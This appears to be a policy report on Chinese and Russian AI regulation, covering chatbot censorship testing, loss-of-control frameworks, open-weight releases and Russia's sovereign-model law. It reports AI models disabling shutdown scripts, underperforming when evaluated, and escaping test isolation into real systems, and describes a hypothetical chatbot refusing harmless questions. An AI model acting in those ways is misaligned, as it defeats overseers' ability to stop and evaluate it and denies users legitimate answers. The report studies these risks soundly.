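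By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies. Regulators also intervene after launch. Between April and July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. It later reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms, including the security company 360, had improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic material.

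Since September 2025, companies have also had to label what their systems generate. The label has a visible part, such as a caption on a video, and a hidden part in the file's metadata. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance guide, lists the technical standard for these labels as mandatory. Social media platforms must check for the hidden part and warn viewers when a post is, or appears to be, AI-generated. Labels make a political deepfake easier to trace and less likely to deceive, though they don't stop anyone from publishing one.

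The newest rules cover services that imitate a person and keep up a continuing emotional relationship with the user, such as AI companions. The CAC and four other bodies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. A provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial branch of the CAC when, among other cases, it launches such a service, substantially changes the service's technology, reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users, or discovers a possible risk to national security or the public interest (Han Kun, 2026). Providers may not set out to replace people's social lives, control users psychologically or make them dependent. They must also tell users clearly that they are talking to a machine.

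Children receive the most protection. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026) explains that companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and need a parent's consent before offering under-14s any other service of this kind. An earlier draft required a human to take over a conversation in a crisis, such as when a user talks of suicide. The final text requires only that companies take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It also exempts tutoring bots and productivity assistants. Han Kun adds that companies need a user's separate consent before training models on these conversations, so the usual industry practice of letting users opt out may no longer be enough.

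These rules suggest that China regulates AI for reasons beyond protecting the Party. Most of their specific duties deal with loneliness, addiction and children, which also worry parents and legislators in democracies. Still, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) notes that the draft of December 2025 listed national security first among its banned content. The older duties on political content also remain in force.

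### The test that a chatbot has to pass

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) explains how a company can show that its chatbot upholds core socialist values, which the interim measures do not. It is the November 2025 testing standard, GB/T 45654-2025, and its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not binding by itself. But its introduction states that it supports the filing and testing of services that can shape public opinion, and a company that ignored it would risk its permission to launch. Its American translators add that the authorities may struggle to enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and often release new models.

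The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups. For each risk, a company must write a minimum number of test questions likely to provoke a bad answer. For the first two groups, it must also collect keywords to help filter training data and check answers.

| Group | Risks | Minimum test questions per risk | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 200 |
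| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 20 | None set |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | None set |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | None set |

These minimums total 1,130 of the 2,000 questions the bank must contain, so companies can choose how to distribute the other 870.

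Despite its name, the first group is only partly political. It includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, which many other countries restrict. The question bank needs no more questions for each of these risks than for age discrimination. The keyword library shows the political emphasis more clearly, because it needs twice as many entries for each risk in the first group as for each type of discrimination. Companies must update the question bank monthly and the keyword library weekly. The weekly updates let them react quickly to a new scandal or protest.

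Control starts with the training data. Before collecting text from a website or other source, a company must check a sample, and it must reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must check the data again after collection and then filter everything that remains. Human reviewers must find at least 96 per cent of a sample of 4,000 items acceptable. For automated checks, which cover at least a tenth of the data, the threshold is 98 per cent. Companies that use foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion, although the standard gives no figure.

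Assessors then test the finished model's answers and its refusals. They ask it at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must reach that score both when people judge the answers and when software does.

To test refusals, the company prepares two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must answer. Assessors draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the second. The questions it must answer cover China's political system, image, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about China.

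Two imaginary services show how this works. Service A makes some mistakes but stays within every limit. Service B's developers have blocked any prompt that mentions an ethnic minority or a former leader, so it also refuses harmless questions about a minority's festivals or a leader's date of birth.

| Check | Limit | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000, judged by people | At least 900 | 940 | 990 |
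| Acceptable answers out of 1,000, judged by software | At least 900 | 935 | 985 |
| Refusals of 300 forbidden questions | At least 285 | 291 (97%) | 300 (100%) |
| Refusals of 300 permitted questions | At most 15 | 9 (3%) | 24 (8%) |
| Result | All four required | Passes | Fails |

Service B does better on the first three checks but still fails, because it must pass every check. For it to pass, its developers would have to train it to answer at least nine more of the permitted questions.

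A model can stay within the limit on refusals without being candid, because an evasive answer is not a refusal. Under the standard, accuracy also depends partly on agreement with "mainstream perception". The easiest way to meet both requirements may be to train a model to repeat the official account. China Media Project found something like this in 2025, when it asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead described the government's care for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes, along with government initiatives. A few questions to three models cannot establish how often this happens, but the answers show that a model can reply at length without providing what the user asked for.

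### How much Chinese models censor

The most careful measurement is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, some from 2023 and some from 2025. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had suppressed on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and in English, but could test Baidu's Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

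Of the prompts in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the essential facts altogether. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 per cent of the time, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 per cent, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 per cent. Refusals therefore separate Chinese models from American ones more clearly than errors do. Some wrong answers omitted the main point, such as a reply about internet censorship that never mentioned the system that blocks foreign websites. Others were made up, as when one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese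 scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

These gaps could have causes other than regulation. Chinese models may learn from already censored Chinese text, in which case they should do much better in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Weaker technology or different customers could also explain the results, but then Chinese models should do badly on harmless subjects too, and the gap in refusals shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one whose version predated the 2023 measures taking effect, though its academic origins may explain its fewer refusals equally well.

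Pan and Xu stress that they cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals. They also tested the models through programming interfaces, whereas consumer apps may delete a whole conversation or suspend an account. They wrote the questions in June 2023, according to their supporting information, and all four Chinese models predate the November 2025 standard. The refusal rates therefore reflect earlier pressure, and newer models may refuse less and evade more. The rates also do not show whether a model would pass the official test, because regulators would want models to refuse many of the 145 questions. One refusal does look like the fault that the 5 per cent limit should catch. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, perhaps because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

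The American models used for comparison are not neutral either. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* which found that several versions of Claude and GPT could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates between 3 and nearly 10 per cent. Chinese propaganda has evidently reached models outside the CAC's authority through their training data. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, compared how often models refused to write flyers and poems critical of governments in different jurisdictions. It warns that applications built on many major models could spread particular governments' restrictions on speech. These findings narrow the contrast with China, but they do not explain a difference as large as 36 per cent against almost none.

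### Weapons and loss of control

A licensed Chinese chatbot should refuse to help with a terrorist attack, because the standard's 31 risks include promoting terrorism and endangering people's health. But none of the 31 concerns weapons uplift, meaning real help to someone trying to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. A model could refuse crude requests and still explain the difficult steps to an expert who asks about them separately. The standard also has no test for whether a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists being switched off.

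An earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), did tell companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself. It also told them to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The passage set no threshold and prescribed no test, so companies could have satisfied it with very little work. The 2025 standard omits it. Its removal suggests that the drafters wanted requirements that assessors could check, though they may also have intended to deal with extreme risks elsewhere. By then the CAC's standards bodies were discussing those risks in non-binding frameworks.

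The interim measures leave another gap because they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. This exemption makes sense if the danger is mass persuasion, which requires public access to a model, but less sense if the danger is loss of control. A Chinese company whose agents escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did, would not have broken the interim measures, although it might have broken China's cybersecurity law.

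Ten government bodies issued rules on ethics review in 2026 that go somewhat further. Han Kun explains that the rules cover AI research at universities, institutes and companies, and that outside experts must review three kinds of high-risk project a second time. One is highly autonomous decision-making in safety-critical settings, which is closer to loss of control than anything in the generative AI standard. Another is algorithms that can guide social consciousness, so these rules also address political influence. Developers can skip the second review if they have already filed their system under the content rules and the filing included an ethics review.

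## How loss of control entered Chinese official policy

The CAC and its standards committee, TC260, address the dangers missing from the chatbot standard in the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, a voluntary series published every September since 2024. The first framework described loss of control as a possible future risk. The third also lists uncontrolled behaviour among the defects of today's models. It came out two months after Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control.

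### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The framework lists loss of control under ethical risks, beside discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. According to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, its drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek external power, and so compete with humans for control. Most of this is familiar from Western safety research, except for self-awareness, which the usual argument for power-seeking does not require.

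Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, added an earlier stage to the scenario. AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. If ability can jump like this, regulators cannot count on seeing mild versions of the problem before the severe one. The framework also adopted a new overarching principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, a commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks "into policy considerations" (translated by Sheehan and Singer).

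Framework 2.0 uses "loss of control" for AI systems that escape human direction, but also for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that might reach terrorists through AI systems. It proposes to reduce the second risk, which is one of misuse, by keeping sensitive material out of training data. For the first, it recommends that people keep the final decision and that developers build in circuit breakers and "one-click control".

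Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control. Christiano and Amodei also fear recursive self-improvement, but the preface sets no limit on it.

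The more concrete change comes in item 2.1.1(d), under the heading "behaviour deviates from expectations". It says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safeguards. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' commands. A box beside the item describes cases that the industry has reported. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolation and entered real systems. The box names no company, but the last case matches the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier.

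These reports weaken the case for the previous year's circuit breakers. A circuit breaker works only if the model cannot tamper with it, and a developer can trust a test of it only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. The drafters acknowledge that such behaviour poses new challenges to interrupting AI systems and to the validity of safety evaluations.

They also classify the behaviour differently. In 2024, loss of control was an ethical question about the future. In 2026, item 2.1.1(d) is listed with made-up answers among the inherent defects of models, and a separate item covers agents that launch cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. Bengio and colleagues likewise class loss of control as a malfunction. It is easier to tell an engineer to fix a malfunction than to resolve an ethical worry. Framework 3.0 still includes the larger risk that AI might break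 free of human control.

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new emphasis in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Since late 2025, he said, models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so an agent's online actions now have physical effects. A nine-page appendix on managing agents would have organisations give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk operations, and cancel the agent's credentials when it is retired. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure. Such controls would help a company whose agent has too much access to its payment system, but they would do less against a model that can steal credentials or persuade the person who approves its requests.

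Despite these warnings, Framework 3.0 still puts innovation first. It takes "promoting the innovative development of AI as the first task", and calls the prevention of risk the starting point and end goal of governance. The formula dates from Framework 1.0, so the drafters have added warnings each year while keeping innovation in first place. Under the first principle, officials should tolerate mistakes in controlled trials of new technology but act promptly against risks to the public, national security and "human survival and development". The same opening section calls for research into agreed norms for catastrophic risks. Officials could therefore cite Framework 3.0 to justify either approving a new model or delaying it.

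### Ideology and export controls on the same list

OhmyNews observes that Framework 3.0 covers the catastrophic risks that American lawmakers discuss, but that its list is much longer. It includes unlawful information that threatens the state's ideological security, and cognitive warfare, in which an adversary tries to shape how a population thinks. It also includes "information cocoons", in which personalised feeds and users' own choices close people off from other views, as well as damage to cultural diversity and the strain AI puts on carbon targets.

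Some of these concerns are shared in the West, where critics have worried about filter bubbles for years and the EU's code of practice makes companies assess harmful manipulation. The difference is clearest in ideological security, which protects the Party's own doctrine, and in item 2.1.4(c). The drafters write there that "individual countries" maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and export controls, creating a prominent risk that chips, software, tools and services will become unavailable. They mean above all the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

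An embargo is an odd entry in a list of AI's inherent risks, alongside software flaws and poisoned training data. A hospital or power company that loses access to updates arguably has a safety problem, whatever the cause. But the entry also classifies a rival's policy as a safety hazard, which is useful to a government that wants the policy lifted. Framework 1.0 already had an almost identical entry, so it was not invented for the talks with Trump in September 2026. According to OhmyNews, the framework's appendix on trustworthy AI also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

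OhmyNews concludes that Americans fear technology escaping from human beings, while China fears it escaping from the order of state and society. This fairly describes what the Chinese list adds, but not the whole list, because 2.1.1(d) is about technology escaping from human beings.

### The people who carried the idea

Scientists raised the subject before officials did. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the extinction statement of May 2023. That July he told the UN Security Council that people had not given superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. In October 2023, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) records five meetings of the group, two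 of them in China.

At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including autonomous replication and power-seeking. Both appeared in Framework 1.0 six months later. The meeting may have influenced the drafters, but they could also have found the same ideas in any survey of Western work. The meeting did bring these terms to Beijing with the backing of some of China's most respected scientists. The group's concerns extend beyond loss of control. In its London statement of April 2026, the group warned that people outside government with limited skills might, within a year, master some cyberattack methods that only states now have.

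Several organisations then began working on the subject regularly. Concordia AI, Brian Tse's research group, follows Chinese policy in a newsletter and tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. With the Shanghai AI Laboratory, it wrote a framework that calls for developers to test for extreme-risk capabilities before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. CnAISDA, the safety association that Yao and others helped to build, gave these circles a semi-official organisation. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to *AI Safety in China #19*.

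In July 2025, CnAISDA hosted a session in Shanghai that both Yao and Hinton attended. There, a government-affiliated telecommunications research academy presented an expanded version of the safety pledge that seventeen Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. The technology site IT Home reported that the new version added a commitment to guard against the risks of frontier AI. Around the end of the year, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* noted that an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC helps to organise, had proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier AI.

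Company leaders and younger researchers have followed. Tsinghua CISS writes that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, now discuss artificial general intelligence in public and stress safety evaluation. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety grew by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia's annual report, as cited in a Jewish World Review column. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University wrote a report on risk and ethics in "the age of superintelligence" for a forum at the July 2026 Shanghai conference.

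In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. On 17 July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. According to The Straits Times, he asked the authorities to watch closely the risks inherent in AI and those from its use, and said that AI should "always remain under human control".

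China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already used these words in October 2023, but a speech by the top leader carries more weight at home than a diplomatic text. Officials seeking staff or money for work on loss of control can now quote Xi. Framework 3.0 in effect quotes him, since its principle on preventing loss of control ends with the same phrase and lists the monitoring, warning and response systems he had asked for in 2025.

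### From speeches to duties

Most of China's measures on loss of control still count as guidance on the four-step scale, though some are moving towards law.

| Measure | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech in Shanghai | July 2026 | Mention |
| Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Voluntary guidance |
| Companies' safety pledge, with a later clause on frontier risks | December 2024 and July 2025 | Voluntary guidance |
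| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | Revised in 2025 | Law, but without new duties for AI developers |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Between guidance and a binding duty |
| National standard on agent safety | In drafting | Binding duty, once in force |

Although the clause in the Cybersecurity Law has statutory force, it does not require developers to do anything specific about loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats the clause as a signal of continued attention from policymakers.

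The agent guidelines, which the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued on 8 May 2026, are more specific. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and call for developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. They also say that users should know which decisions an agent can make by itself and should keep the final say. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, points out that the guidelines are a policy document, although news reports often call them rules.

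Ignoring the guidelines and frameworks could still be expensive for a company. The same lawyers explain that existing laws on cybersecurity, personal data and contracts apply when an agent does damage. Suppose an administrator's agent keeps a password in its memory, and an ordinary user then gets it to open an unauthorised account. The company may face administrative penalties and civil claims for failing to limit the agent's permissions or keep proper logs. Regulators and courts can use these documents to see what a careful company would have done. Wen similarly told CCTV that Framework 3.0, though not mandatory, is a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies.

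The standard on agent safety would go further, because Chinese law requires compliance with mandatory national standards. Tse expects it to be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. How far it deals with loss of control will depend on its tests. Assessors can easily check whether an agent has its own identity or whether a person can interrupt it, and China has already published guidance on agents' identities. It would be much harder to check whether an agent behaves well only while assessors are watching. A standard built around the easy checks would make agents easier to identify and interrupt, but might miss the deception that Framework 3.0 describes.

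The state has shown that it can hold back AI products when it wants to. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, but those rules mainly covered content. There is no comparable public case of Chinese regulators stopping a model because people might lose control of it.

### Why China still releases its best models openly

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, make this gap more serious. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it or turn it off for everybody. Once thousands of people have copies, no company or regulator can recall them all, and a user can remove the safeguards. China's leading developers release models this way, and the government has encouraged them.

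Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 expressed both sides of Chinese policy. He urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about the pace of AI. The day before, the developer Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. In August, Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

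Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that flaws in a base model would spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. Its only remedy was to assess how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Framework 3.0 adds that people may remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. But it also criticizes closed models, because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can't check them.

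That is a reasonable point, and the July breach gave it some support. Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. But the argument is about defending a network, and it leaves open how anyone would regain control of a dangerous model after strangers had copied it.

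Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials in Beijing did not consider open distribution an unacceptable risk. It adds that open release puts Chinese technology into workflows around the world and looks generous while American companies keep even their older models closed. These benefits are immediate and visible, while the harm from a model that cannot be withdrawn is still hypothetical.

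Policy had begun to shift by the autumn. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Kimi's developer had limited the model's use for cyber offence. China also introduced export controls on AI in October, though Concordia described them in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

### How much the official concern means

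Many sceptics think the frameworks reflect diplomacy more than fear. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* sets out their case. They accuse Beijing of a long history of dissembling in military contacts and arms control, and expect it to use AI safety talks as cover for complaints about export controls. Item 2.1.4(c) fits this suspicion well. ChinaFile also gives the opposing view that frontier AI has changed very quickly since the Biden administration, and that Chinese officials have paid more attention to its risks as it has.

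Evidence from within the state supports a milder doubt, that officials believe in the danger but do not consider it urgent. Concordia reports that around the end of 2025, a major think tank with ties to the state acknowledged that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. Many in the Western safety community would disagree with that approach, because they multiply the probability of a disaster by its size, while ranking risks by near-term likelihood puts even extinction low on the list. The think tank made its ranking before the July breach and might judge the likelihood differently now.

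The list of AI risks that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published in September 2026 omits loss of control, which is harder to explain because the list came after the breach. According to HK01's summary, *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he puts political security first and describes hostile forces that use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and wage cognitive war. The other five risks are cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. A state security minister naturally thinks about enemies, and Wang Lihong of the CAC had warned about models escaping earlier that month. The two officials probably reflect the work of their own institutions, so neither list represents the whole government.

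Sheehan and Singer ask who Framework 2.0 was written for. It is more likely to show what its drafters think and which rules will follow if they wrote it for Chinese ministries and companies than if they wrote it mainly for foreigners, as a piece of diplomacy. Some features suggest a foreign audience. The framework cites China's Global AI Governance Initiative, came with an official English translation and calls for countries to share information about threats.

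They find stronger signs that the framework was meant for a domestic audience. The CAC released it at its cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different initiative. The 2024 framework had already led to technical standards. Ten days after Framework 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of its deployment. A government that only wanted to impress foreign diplomats would have little reason to start this work.

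The same test gives a similar answer for Framework 3.0. Its release shortly before Xi met Trump in Washington could suggest a diplomatic purpose, but the cybersecurity week takes place every September. By OhmyNews's count, 26 research bodies, universities and companies worked on it, and much of its text instructs people who build or run AI systems. It also promotes China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, so the drafters had foreign readers in mind too.

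However, the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer cite concern the labelling of AI-generated content, which serves the older policy of content control. They show that guidance from TC260 can become binding, but not that its guidance on loss of control will. The agent standard is the first serious test of whether it will. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* offers a more bureaucratic explanation for the yearly updates, arguing that the CAC has become more cautious about new binding laws and uses the frameworks to keep its influence over AI policy.

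The effect on Chinese models was small at first. Concordia's monitoring for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. These findings predate the agent guidelines and Xi's speech, so they are evidence only about Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0.

Sheehan and Singer also suggest that the Party has its own reason to worry about loss of control. An AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control, and the Party is unusually reluctant to let any powerful organisation or technology act independently. Its leaders could take the danger seriously without being persuaded by Western researchers. But they also want AI to revive a slowing economy and support an ageing population, and they fear dependence on American technology. China has therefore pushed to put AI into every industry since early 2026, Outlook India notes,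 and has not adopted the broad slowdown that many in the Western safety community want.

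## Political order and sovereignty in Russia, the Gulf, Vietnam and Central Asia

Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia all punish political speech that their governments consider dangerous. But none of them is known to make every public chatbot pass a political test before launch, as China does. If "order first" describes a type of government, their AI rules should be more like China's. The five countries rely mostly on older criminal and media laws, which apply to chatbot text as they do to newspaper text. Their newer AI laws and strategies deal largely with other matters, such as dependence on foreign technology in Russia and economic growth in the Gulf.

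### Putin's case against foreign models

Vladimir Putin has set out his views on AI over several years at AI Journey, a Moscow conference run by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. In November 2023 he called Western models "xenophobic" and accused them of cancelling Russian culture, according to Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023). Two years later he described home-grown generative AI as a matter of national sovereignty, saying that language models spread so much information that they can shape the outlook of whole countries (TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*). He also called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian models (Bryanski's *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, 2025).

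Putin gave the fullest version in November 2026. According to *IN BRIEF*, a summary by the state news agency TASS, he said that a model trained on foreign values "subtly prompts these very values to millions of users". He also warned that a foreign supplier could press a "button" and make everything stop working, or covertly use the software for its own ends. He recalled the difficulties Russian businesses faced when many Western technology companies left after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. He wants Russia to train its own models on digitised archives and other domestic data. The daily Kommersant quotes him as saying in the same speech that the aim is to prove the advantage of Russian values as well as to preserve them.

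The worry about supply is well founded, although Putin leaves out why the suppliers left. The evidence about values is more mixed. Pan and Xu's tests of Chinese and American chatbots suggest that a Russian who asks an American model about the war in Ukraine may well get an answer that the Kremlin dislikes. But the evidence Putin himself cites is weak. According to the weekly Argumenty i Fakty, he pointed to "subliminal learning", in which one language model passes traits to another through training data. In the best-known experiment, published by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a model given a liking for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect generally did not appear when the two models came from different base models, and the experiment does not show that people absorb values by reading a chatbot's answers.

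Russian developers build on Chinese models. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) cites tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, which found that the main Russian models other than Sberbank's GigaChat are built on Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex, the country's leading search company, acknowledges in its documentation that it started training from Qwen's parameters, which saved a great deal of time. GigaChat's developers admit they took inspiration from DeepSeek. *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*, from the Czech public television channel ČT24, points out that China requires its models to follow core socialist values, which may differ from Russian values as much as Western ones do.

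Open-weight models therefore make Putin's "button" less of a danger, because Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen that runs on a Russian server. The other danger remains, since the copy keeps whatever political slant Alibaba trained into it unless Yandex removes it through further training. Full independence would need computing power that Russia lacks. bne IntelliNews puts the combined hardware budget of all Russian AI companies at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, compared with at least $635 billion in capital spending planned for 2026 by four American firms.

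### A values test for favoured models

Putin signed Russia's first dedicated AI law on 26 July 2026. It applies to large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, and its main provisions took effect on 1 September. According to Interfax, the law's explanatory note lists its aims as faster development and adoption of such models, "state and technological independence", and the security of the individual, society and the state. Russian, like Chinese, uses one word for both safety and security (*bezopasnost* in Russian), so the last aim could mean either.

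The law creates two privileged categories of model. A Russian-controlled company must develop a "sovereign" model at every stage and be able to reproduce its training. A "national" model may include openly licensed foreign components. For either category, the developer must process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and show that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include patriotism, service to the Fatherland, the strong family and historical memory, but also human rights and mercy. The government has not yet decided how to test models for these values. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), these provisions should take effect on 1 March 2027.

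Companies that do not want either status can ignore the values test. The law does not prohibit foreign models, but it lets the government specify cases in which only sovereign or national ones may be used (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). According to the explanatory note, this provision is meant mainly for state information systems, and existing systems that keep their data in Russia have until September 2032 to switch. For now the test resembles Trump's order on "woke AI" more than China's filing system, because it determines which models the state will support and use but does not restrict the rest of the market.

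Russia's rules on labels are even looser. Labelling a video made with AI is optional, and the largest online platforms only have to give users a way to do it. The site www1.ru reported in *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) that legislators had removed a compulsory label from the draft and left liability for later rules. A government preoccupied with political deepfakes would be unlikely to drop the requirement, but Russia already has other ways to control what people publish. Since March 2022, for example, courts have been able to impose up to 15 years in prison for "false information" about the armed forces.

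Critics disagree about what the law is for. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* describes the values clause as a way to turn AI into a propaganda weapon. That judgement comes from a country at war with Russia, and whether it is right will depend largely on the test procedure, which is still missing. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the Russian software company InfoWatch, argued that the law would entrench Sberbank and Yandex while ignoring security and giving citizens almost no protection from automated decisions. She lobbies for rival companies, but the law's text supports much of her complaint. Its specific safety duties, such as secure operation and technical documentation, apply only to developers of sovereign and national models.

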